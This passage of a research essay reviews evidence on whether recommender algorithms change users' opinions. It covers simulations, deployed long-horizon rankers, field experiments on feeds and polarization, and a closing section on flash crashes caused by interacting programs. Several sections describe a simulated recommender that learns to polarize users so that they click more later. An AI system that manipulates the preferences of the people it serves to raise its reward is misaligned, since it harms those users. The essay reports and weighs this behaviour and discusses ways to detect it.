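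A possible fix is to rotate learners among groups of users, so that no learner benefits from the changes it causes. This worked in the game but not on the news site.

Companies test versions of a ranker on users and keep the one with the best figures, which is a kind of outer loop run by hand. A version that happened to make its users easier to please would have an advantage, even if it was trained only to get the next click. This extrapolates from the paper, and the pressure is probably weak because a company compares a few versions at a time rather than a large population.

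### Simulated manipulation

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) examined what a program that does plan ahead would learn. They used the term "user tampering" for influencing a user's opinions to get more engagement later. They diagrammed the causal links in a recommendation system and found that a recommendation affects the user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks are the reward. Designers can't easily remove this path.

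Their simulated program recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five types of user. A "strong left" user, for instance, initially clicked left-wing articles 40% of the time and centrist and right-wing ones 10% of the time each. Loosely following research on polarization, they added a rule that seeing articles from the opposing side made users keener on their own side's articles.

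With left-wing users, the program learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist articles to identify the users' politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked but which hardened their views. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the users were now much more likely to click. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It showed centrists, whom it couldn't usefully polarize, the articles they liked.

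This looks a lot like Russell's story, but a crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten steps, and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept settling on the manipulative strategy although a mostly harmless one earned about as much. But the commercial incentive to polarize people may be weak, since doing so on purpose gained little over a simple rule even in a simulation built to make it easy. Kasirzadeh and Evans also chose a simple learning method that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually, a guarantee that the large neural networks on real platforms lack.

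*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) describes an attempt at a remedy, in which a company would predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. The researchers trained a neural network on thousands of simulated histories of what users saw and chose. The network inferred users' tastes from their choices and then projected how those tastes would develop under a different recommender.

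To judge the projected changes, the researchers listed a few "safe shifts" that they trusted not to be too bad, rather than defining good changes. One is no change from the user's initial tastes. Another is the change that would occur if the user saw random items, a rough stand-in for life without a recommender. They then scored the items each user chose by three sets of tastes: those the user had developed by then, the initial ones, and those the user would have developed with random items. The penalized version of the recommender had to do well on all three.

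| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but with items that its users would have found worthless before they started using it. The myopic recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely fixed the problem, and it still helped when the researchers trained the recommender on the network's projections instead of on the simulated users themselves.

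The penalized recommender got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalized long-horizon recommender and 8% less than the myopic one. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but few companies would voluntarily accept either figure.

In the paper's simulation, some tastes made users more predictable and so more profitable. The researchers chose this setup so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they warn that real settings may not have that property. More importantly, they write that the degree to which manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice "has yet to be measured". Three years earlier, Russell's book had described existing algorithms as already exerting such influence.

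Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the reasoning behind safe shifts promising but the execution lacking, because some people welcome the changes a recommender causes. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, and a penalty on unusual changes would discourage a system from helping. Ashton and Franklin want recommenders to learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, and perhaps to ask before changing anything. They admit that a system might then learn to change the meta-preferences instead.

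### What platforms train

The simulations matter for today's feeds only if companies train their ranking models for long-term results. Most of these models learn to predict users' immediate reactions, but companies have been trying for years to make them optimize over longer periods.

Facebook replaced its older prediction models for some push notifications with a reinforcement-learning system. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Horizon*, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls "the clearest public account" of such a system in real use. For each possible notification, the program estimates the total future reward from sending it, Q(send), and from dropping it, Q(drop), and sends it if Q(send) is higher by a large enough margin. Activity on Facebook counts as reward, and each notification sent carries a small penalty. Facebook retrained the model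 every day on the results of its own decisions. In a live test, it performed about as well as the old system at first and then did better.

This is a real long-horizon policy on a huge platform, and it shows that companies will use one when it benefits them, but it is weak evidence for Russell's story. The program can only send a notification or hold it back. It might get people into the habit of opening the app, but it cannot control which political videos they watch. Gauci and colleagues don't compare it with a myopic version of the same program, so the improvement may not come from the longer horizon.

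A closer match is a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to the relationship between each viewer and each video author. The program receives rewards when the viewer clicks, watches properly, follows the author and finally sends a gift, which brings in revenue. It then raises or lowers that author's items in the viewer's ranking. In live tests, it increased engagement and the platform's revenue.

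Like the long-horizon policy in the example, this program gains by showing a viewer an author today so that the viewer later becomes a follower, and then a paying one. Its stated aim is to strengthen the "mutual stickiness" between viewer and author. But we can't tell from a rise in revenue whether the program made viewers fonder of certain authors or just got better at finding authors they would have liked anyway.

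Other parts of Kuaishou also use signals beyond the next click. *SaFRO* (2026) describes live tests of a reinforcement-learning method for the app's search results, along with a model that predicts whether a user will return the next day. *SWIM* (2026) describes a model for the main feed that learns from whole sessions and picks the best of about 70 candidate lists.

Pinterest has pursued a similar goal with a different method. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that return visits are too rare, too late and too hard to trace to any one recommendation to make a good training signal. They looked for behavior within a session that predicts whether people come back, such as whether a recommendation leads to later saves and downloads, and trained the ordinary prediction models to forecast that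 behavior. This avoids reinforcement learning, which is more delicate, but still ranks items partly by what they lead to. By 2026 Pinterest was using the approach in its home feed, related items, search and notifications.

One of Pinterest's training signals explicitly rewards changes in users. If a user engages with an item unlike their established interests, the example counts double in training. Pinterest does this because it thinks people with more interests stay longer. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. This deployed recommender therefore gains when its users take up something new, and it pushes them towards broader tastes, whereas Russell feared narrower ones. The direction seems to depend on what the company has found profitable.

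An earlier Pinterest project, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), trained the ranking of related items to predict later visits to the same item, and tested it for two months on about 12 million users per group. Three of these systems had small measured effects on how often people use the app:

| System | What it looks ahead to | Effect in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest home feed (Wang and colleagues) | Downloads and screenshots later in the session | Weekly users +0.1% |
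| Pinterest related items (*Save, Revisit, Retain*) | Later visits to the same item | Active users +0.10% |
| Kuaishou main feed (*SWIM*) | The whole session | Seven-day retention +0.048% |

Some systems also optimize for the long term less than their descriptions suggest. Matveev and colleagues point out that two deployed recommenders that use reinforcement learning, OneRec and OxygenREC, train the new model to agree with an existing ranking model, not to maximize long-term reward. Their own long-horizon method has only been tested on recorded data. *RecoMind* (2025) describes switching from ordinary prediction to reinforcement learning as costly and risky for a company, and recommends keeping the new policy close to the old one. This would also limit how far a recommender could move toward strategies nobody has seen before.

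### Is the gain big enough to learn?

Russell's passage drew objections in an online discussion among people who mostly take AI risk seriously. The person who started the discussion accepted that a sophisticated enough system would manipulate its users, but doubted that current ones do. They argued that changing people is hard, and that any gain in predictability would probably disappear in the noise and would in any case be much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like.

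Pinterest's experience supports this. Even with hundreds of measurements of a user's behavior, Wang and colleagues could only moderately predict which occasional users were about to become regular ones. Given one user who became regular and one who didn't, their model would rank the first higher 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Working out which single recommendation caused the change is harder still.

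But noise matters less at the scale of a whole platform. *SWIM* reports a 0.048% rise in retention, with an error range of 0.01% to 0.09%, after a week's test on 5% of Kuaishou's traffic. A company that can detect such a small effect could also favor a version of its ranker that changes people slightly, without anyone knowing why it tested better. The objection is therefore stronger against a program that learns tricks for particular users, as in the Kasirzadeh and Evans simulation, than against slow selection among whole rankers.

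Another participant suggested that extreme political content gets clicks straight away. If so, training would favor it whether or not it changed anyone's views. In the example, B would start at 0.6, and a myopic policy would choose it at once. The feed could still cause harm by making the user more extreme, but we wouldn't need Russell's explanation that the algorithm has learned to change people to get more clicks.

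There was also some disagreement about what counts as changing a preference. A video site can introduce someone to a new channel and collect clicks on it for months, but the viewer may have liked that sort of thing all along and just not known the channel existed. Others thought the difference between information and preference too small to matter, since someone who watches many political videos and becomes devoted to a movement has changed in a way most people would care about.

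### Telling a strategy from a side effect

Kasirzadeh and Evans's test compares the policy that training produced with the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't alter what users want. If the two policies make different choices in the same situation, the system is exploiting its influence. In the example, if B is fixed at 0.4, the long-horizon policy goes back to A, which shows that it was recommending B in order to change the user. If B starts at 0.6, the system recommends it in both worlds, and any change in the user is a side effect.

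A company can't hold real people's tastes fixed, but it could look for the same pattern. A ranker with a strategy of changing its users would keep showing certain items even when it predicted that others would do better in the short run. It would do this mainly with users whose tastes can change, and less after being retrained with a shorter horizon.

Ordinary experimentation also gives up clicks now to gain more later, because the system has to try things to find out what people like. But experimentation should decline once the system has learned their tastes, while cultivation continues for as long as the user keeps changing. Ashton and Franklin warn that the two are hard to tell apart from the system's own records, which may look the same whether the system has learned users' tastes or those tastes have changed. The company would need to measure tastes separately, for example by showing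 randomly chosen users a neutral selection of items before and after a period of recommendations.

By 2018, Facebook had a tool that could help test whether a recommender gains by changing its users. Before using reinforcement learning on a problem, Facebook's engineers ran the tool to estimate how strongly the program's actions affected each recorded feature of a user's later state, and whether those features helped to predict reward. Gauci and colleagues built it to screen out problems where planning ahead would be pointless. The same estimates would show which features of its users a recommender can change, and which of those changes would increase its reward.

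Whether a recommender changes its users as a learned strategy or as a side effect matters more for forecasts about advanced AI than for today's users, who are no better off if the change is accidental. A learned strategy should improve as systems get better at planning, whereas a side effect might grow, shrink or stay the same. The live tests at Pinterest and Kuaishou don't settle which is happening, because they mostly count clicks, minutes, payments and return visits, which would rise in either case. Outsiders can't run the full test because it requires access to the training process as well as to the users.

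## What experiments on real feeds have found

Academics have run experiments that can show how a feed affects people's opinions, which the platforms' live tests can't. They change the feeds of randomly chosen users, leave other people's feeds alone and survey both groups afterwards. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the feed rather than from the kind of people who use it.

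Many of these studies measure affective polarization, which is hostility towards supporters of the other political party. Participants usually report it on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between how Americans rate their own party and the other one has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades.

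### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiments took place around the US presidential election of November 2020, when Meta worked with outside academics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 volunteers on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram for three months. Some kept the usual ranked feed, and the others saw posts in reverse chronological order.

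People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes, including affective polarization, did not measurably change.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes a second experiment, which removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. These users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, clicked on partisan news less often, and ended up knowing less about the news. Again, the researchers detected no change in opinions. Nor did they detect one in a third experiment, which reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources. The Niskanen Center's summary of the project, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, concluded that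 "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization".

That conclusion slightly overstates what the experiments found. Switching to chronological order changes many things at once, and on Facebook it increased untrustworthy content and removed some uncivil content. If those two changes pushed attitudes in opposite directions, their effects could have canceled out.

### The emergency measures

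The ranked feed in the comparison also differed from Facebook's usual one, because Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The chronological-feed paper did not report these changes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate the effect of the changes, and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day.

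Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy items for every 100 in a chronological feed of the same size. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, an ordinary ranked feed would have had about 78. But the experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, and the drop began on November 3, so a rough adjustment gives about 68. Either way, an ordinary ranked feed would still have had less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but by a smaller margin.

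This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues add that false election claims may have been surging at the time, in which case 24% understates the measures' effect.

The dispute also affects the interpretation of the finding on attitudes. If Facebook had temporarily calmed its ranked feed, comparing that feed with a chronological one is weaker evidence of what ranking does in a normal month. Guess and colleagues had warned that a different ranking system might have given different results, but critics found this warning insufficient. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures, and that nobody can properly check the work of academics who rely on a platform's own data and categories.

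Meta had an obvious reason, unrelated to the research, for taking the measures. But Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms, unlike researchers, don't register their plans in advance, so a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to look better.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The most informative experiment on a platform's own ranking didn't need the company's cooperation, because in 2023 X let users choose between a "For you" feed ranked by its algorithm and a chronological "Following" feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people finished.

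About three-quarters of the users had been using the ranked feed before the experiment, and the rest the chronological one. The researchers could therefore test the effects of turning the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table shows these effects in standard deviations, compared with similar users who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
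|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on current issues to the right. For example, 25% of those who switched to it thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning it off had no detectable effect, although that experiment had three times as many participants (3,759 compared with 1,206) and so a better chance of detecting a small one.

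The likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed users more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organizations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, and once you follow an account, its posts also appear in your chronological feed. The researchers checked this with users who had shared the contents of their feeds. If those given the algorithm had returned to chronological order, they would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never left it.

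This changes how the Facebook result can be interpreted. Everyone in that experiment had used the ranked feed for years, so it could test the effect of removing the feed but not any effect the algorithm had already had on them.

One reason for caution is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and keener on hard news than the rest. The results held after adjusting for these differences, but an unmeasured trait, such as a liking for control, might explain why these people reacted differently. The effects also seem to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views hardly changing. They may also be specific to X in 2023, since Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the platform owner's preferences.

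### Moving hostile posts

Swapping one whole feed for another doesn't show which posts matter. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested one kind of post directly, using a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024; a later version appeared in *Science* in 2025). A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for undemocratic practices or opposition to working with the other side. Before the experiment, these posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

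The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. Participants rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did. In the other experiment, the extension added hostile posts that matched the reader's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%, and participants rated the other party 2.5 degrees colder than the control group did.

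Oddly, a small increase in hostile posts had as much effect as removing almost all of them. Perhaps the added posts were particularly potent, but the estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming, roughly the range of values that fit the data, is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Participants also felt less angry and sad while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, but this effect had worn off by the final survey.

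About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much people used X or how often they liked and reshared posts.

Stray and colleagues tried something similar on a larger scale, with 9,386 people using Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. They tested five rankings. Two promoted qualities such as compassion and reasoning in posts, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third showed posts that break political stereotypes, a fourth showed political posts likely to appeal to both parties, and the last added news from reliable outlets.

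On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees, partly because participants felt less warmly towards their own party. The full index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. The study had ten main outcomes, and if the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one statistically significant result about 40% of the time. But all five rankings had effects in the same direction, and the result is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found, which makes a fluke less likely.

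A company's interests and the public's didn't always conflict. The new rankings reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but raised it on X by 0.32 minutes, so X's own ranking apparently wasn't the best available for keeping people on the site. Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, especially with the ranking that added news, which was also one of the two that reduced polarization most. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

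Neither team tested whether ranking for engagement is the reason people see hostile posts. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed showed more angry posts than a chronological one, and a later experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, supports that finding. In the Bluesky experiment, described in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), a team led by William Brady randomly gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by expected engagement, one was chronological and one limited the reach of the most extreme and prolific posters.

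The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share any differently. After the election, users of the feed that reined in extreme posters enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. The researchers wrote the ranking programs themselves, so this study is free of the uncertainty over what Facebook was running in 2020. However, their engagement feed only imitates those of large platforms, and Bluesky's users lean left.

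### YouTube's "rabbit hole"

Early audits seemed to support the popular claim that YouTube's recommender leads people step by step to extreme videos. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues analyzed more than 330,000 videos and 72 million comments. They found that many people who commented on far-right channels had earlier commented on milder ones.

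That shows that people moved towards the extreme, but not why. Someone who is already drifting to the right will watch more right-wing videos whether or not the site recommends them. The team also followed YouTube's recommendations, but without the viewing history a real user would have. They could reach far-right channels through the site's channel recommendations but not through its video recommendations.

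Separating the algorithm's effect from the viewer's choices requires knowing what the same person would have watched without making those choices. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues approximated this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). They had automated accounts watch the same videos as real users until YouTube had learned those users' tastes. Then one account kept copying the person's real choices, while others chose from the recommendations by a fixed rule.

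The researchers compared people with bots that had the same viewing history but only followed recommendations. On average, relying on recommendations alone led to less partisan viewing, especially for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. For example, with invented numbers, if a person watched 40 highly partisan videos out of the next 100 and the matching bot watched 25, the person's own choices would account for the other 15. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside each video adjusted after about 30 of them.

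The bot experiments took place after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to promote borderline content less, so they can't show whether earlier critics were wrong about the old system. The experiments also measured what people would watch, rather than what they would come to believe.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues tested how recommendations affect beliefs. Nearly 9,000 people in four experiments used a site that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos. The researchers gave some people balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. Even heavy slanting had little effect on opinions about policy. But the experiments were brief, and Stray and colleagues doubt that results from simulated platforms carry over to real ones.

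None of this rules out harm to a small minority. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that those who see a lot of it are mostly a fringe who seek it out. A small average effect could therefore come from large effects on a few users. If a feed moved one user in a hundred by three standard deviations and left everyone else alone, the average effect would be 0.03 standard deviations, about what Stray and colleagues measured. In a typical survey, this would be hard to distinguish from a tiny change in everyone.

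### A platform with simulated users

Perhaps none of this requires a sophisticated ranking algorithm. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg built a minimal social network of simulated users, each a language model playing a person whose background and politics came from US election surveys. The users could post, repost and follow one another, but no recommender predicted what each of them would like.

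Three familiar problems appeared anyway. Users mostly followed people who shared their politics, a few accounts got most of the attention, and the more partisan users reached larger audiences. Larooij and Törnberg attribute these problems to a feedback loop between reposting and following, in which people repost what provokes them, the reposts bring in new followers, and those followers see more such posts.

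The researchers then tried six remedies, with modest results. Putting the feed in chronological order spread attention more evenly but made extreme voices more prominent. If real platforms work this way, replacing the ranking algorithm would leave much of the trouble in place, because it would come from how people react to each other.

A simulation can show that a few ingredients are enough to produce a result, but not that they produce it on Facebook or X, where a powerful ranker may contribute as much or more. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that simulations depend on strong and often untestable assumptions. The main one here is that a language model playing a Republican or a Democrat reposts and follows as a real one would. Language models are trained on a great deal of social media, so they may simply be reproducing the partisan quarrels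 in that data.

Still, the simulation is a reason not to conclude that a recommender created echo chambers just because they exist on a platform that uses one.

### What the experiments miss

Stray and colleagues' experiment lasted six months, which is long for an experiment. They say that users generally adjust to a change in ranking within about three months, so they think they measured its settled effect. That may be true of how people use a feed, but it is less obvious for political loyalties, which can take years to form. No experiment has compared people who grew up with ranked feeds with otherwise similar people who didn't.

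The X study suggests why experiments that switch people to a chronological feed could miss some of an algorithm's effects. If the algorithm mainly affects whom people follow, much of its effect could happen early and persist after the switch, because people would still see posts from those accounts. People who leave a platform altogether stop seeing those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues think this may be why paying people to leave Facebook in 2018 reduced polarization, while switching feeds to chronological order in 2020 did not.

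Most of the experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people scattered across a country. A participant whose feed has less angry content still talks to friends whose feeds haven't changed, and sees what those friends post. If everyone's feed changed, each person's conversations would change as well, so the total effect could be larger than the one measured in the experiments. The browser-based studies also leave out phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

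Experiments that reorder existing posts can't detect how ranking changes what people write, which may be their largest gap. One political party in Poland said it changed its tone after Facebook changed its ranking for everyone in 2018, but a politician won't do so because 9,000 people have installed a browser extension.

Stray and colleagues expect these missing effects to work in their favor, because creators would write more constructive posts once a platform rewarded them. This is plausible, but creators could also learn to write posts that a classifier labels compassionate but readers find just as divisive. Facebook's experience with comments and reshares suggests that some would try.

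### Changed opinions and predictable users

Stuart Russell claimed that the algorithm changes people *because* changed people are easier to predict. An experiment that finds changed opinions supports the claim that the algorithm changes people, but not the reason he gave. On X, the ranked feed increased engagement and moved opinions to the right. This is consistent with Russell's claim, but a ranker designed only to get the next click could have produced both effects. Posts in the ranked feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so the ranker may have picked popular posts, more of which came from conservative activists, and changed some opinions as a side effect. The company might also have deliberately favored posts from conservative activists.

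The researchers didn't measure whether users became more predictable, or whether the ranker had shown them posts they were less likely to click in order to make them so. Their finding on polarization also fits Russell's account poorly, since he expected users to move towards the extremes.

The experiments by Piccardi and by Stray bear even less directly on this question, because researchers chose which posts to move. They show that a feed can change how people feel about their opponents, so an algorithm that gained from such changes would have an effect it could exploit. They don't show whether any existing algorithm has discovered this.

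### How much harm?

The evidence is strongest on what people see. On both Twitter and Bluesky, ranking by engagement showed users more anger and outrage than chronological order did. But Facebook's ranked feed in 2020 contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological alternative, even after allowing for the emergency measures.

There is also decent evidence that hostile posts make people feel worse about the other party, and that ranking posts differently can undo a little of this. The two studies that reranked real feeds found effects of about 1.5 to 2 degrees. Both papers compare these effects with two and a half to three years of the national trend. The arithmetic is fair, but the comparison makes the effects sound more lasting than anyone has shown. Piccardi and colleagues took their last measurement the day after the experiment ended.

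At 0.6 degrees a year, polarization grew by 24 degrees over four decades. Even if reranking every feed permanently reduced polarization by 2 degrees, it would reverse only about a twelfth of that growth, which was well under way before Facebook opened in 2004. These experiments leave out so much that the full effect of feeds could be several times what they measured, but nobody has shown that it is. Calling recommender systems a main cause of American polarization goes beyond the evidence.

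The evidence that feeds change political opinions comes mainly from one experiment, run on X over a single summer. It is a good experiment, and a feed that changes people's views on a war without their choosing it is worrying whichever way their views move. But people will disagree, depending on their politics, about whether a shift to the right is harmful. The experiment also had no way to test what X's managers intended, so it can't show whether the shift was unwanted.

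## Flash crashes and how interacting programs fail

The harms described so far involve one company's program and its users. But programs also react to each other, and a group of them can fail badly even when each one is simple and does what its owner set it up to do.

### A $23.7 million book about flies

In spring 2011, two pricing rules on Amazon reacted to each other and pushed the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992, into the millions. When a biology lab at Berkeley looked for a spare copy, Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, starting at $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million. The lab's head, Michael Eisen, kept reloading the page to find out why, and he describes what he found in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

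Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full cycle therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

which is a rise of about 27% a day, or a doubling every three days. Eisen's figures fit this closely. On the second day bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more cycles multiply that by 6.7, which gives the peak of $23.7 million on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. Starting from that last price, the loop would need about 51 days to reach the peak, so it may well have been running for weeks before Eisen saw it.

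Both rules made some commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and priced it high enough to cover buying profnath's copy if an order came in. Neither seller had set a maximum price.

The number 1.268 is the loop's gain, which is the size of a change after one trip around the loop divided by its size before. A change keeps growing if the gain is above one, until something outside the loop stops it. It dies out if the gain is below one, but it can do damage first. For example, a 1% fall and the further falls it triggers add up to 2% if the gain is 0.5, and to 10% if the gain is 0.9.

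The gain depends on both programs, so nobody could have found the problem by inspecting only one of them. If profnath's rival had used the same 0.9983 rule, the gain would have been 0.997 and both prices would have drifted slowly down.

### May 6, 2010

The US stock market's "flash crash" involved thousands of traders instead of two, and it left far better records. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, spent almost five months reconstructing it. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their joint report.

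The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades only electronically, at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Traders had been nervous all day about European government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time the waiting offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

A shortage of buyers raises the gain of any loop in which falling prices trigger selling. The gain is the number of contracts that traders sell for each point the price falls, multiplied by the number of points the price falls for each contract sold. If the second figure doubles when the number of waiting buyers halves, the day's decline in offers to buy would have multiplied the gain by about 2.3. A loop with a harmless gain of 0.5 in the morning would have reached 1.13 by half past two, without a change to anyone's program.

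At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used an execution program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", and the sale took about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined human traders with several programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

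The volume rule also created a feedback loop, because the program's sales added to the volume that set its pace. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to this loop. But for this loop alone to keep speeding up the sales, each contract sold would have had to cause more than 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11, contracts' worth of trading within the next minute. That is a lot, but other programs soon began passing the same contracts around, which added to the volume.

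The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders and other middlemen. The high-frequency firms together built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally hold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these to reduce their risk, and the E-mini fell by about 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares.

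By 2:45 real buyers were so scarce that high-frequency traders were mostly trading with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This "hot potato" trading inflated trading volume, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts. The price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds, and offers to buy fell below 1% of their morning level.

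At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It activates when the waiting orders would push the price outside a preset range, then six index points for the E-mini. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders could trade. An auction then set a new starting price. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop.

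The sell program kept running during the recovery, and it sold more than twice as quickly then as it had while prices were falling. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes of falling prices and the remaining 40,000 in the next six minutes or so, when prices were rising fast. Its selling alone was clearly not enough to make the market crash, which also required a shortage of buyers.

### When safeguards make things worse

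A second crisis hit individual shares just as the E-mini began to recover. Many market makers had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far so that staff could check why, and many of these systems stopped at about the same time. The staff had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, whether the exchanges would cancel the day's trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some market makers resumed but offered worse prices, and a significant number left the market completely.

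With so few buyers left, some automatic sell orders matched with placeholder bids of a penny, which firms post to meet a formal duty to quote a price and don't expect anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). At the worst moment, paper losses reached nearly $1 trillion, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016).

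Each firm's decision to stop trading was prudent, but together these decisions left almost nobody to trade with. The exchange's pause stopped and restarted everyone at the same time, so no firm had to trade while the others were absent. For the same reason, giving each AI system its own off switch may not be enough to make a group of them safe.

The trillion-dollar figure overstates the damage. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price, and the main indexes ended the day about 3% down. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades made at prices 60% or more away from their earlier level. But if an automatic order had sold an investor's shares at half price, the trade stood and the investor bore the loss.

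### Sixteen fast accounts

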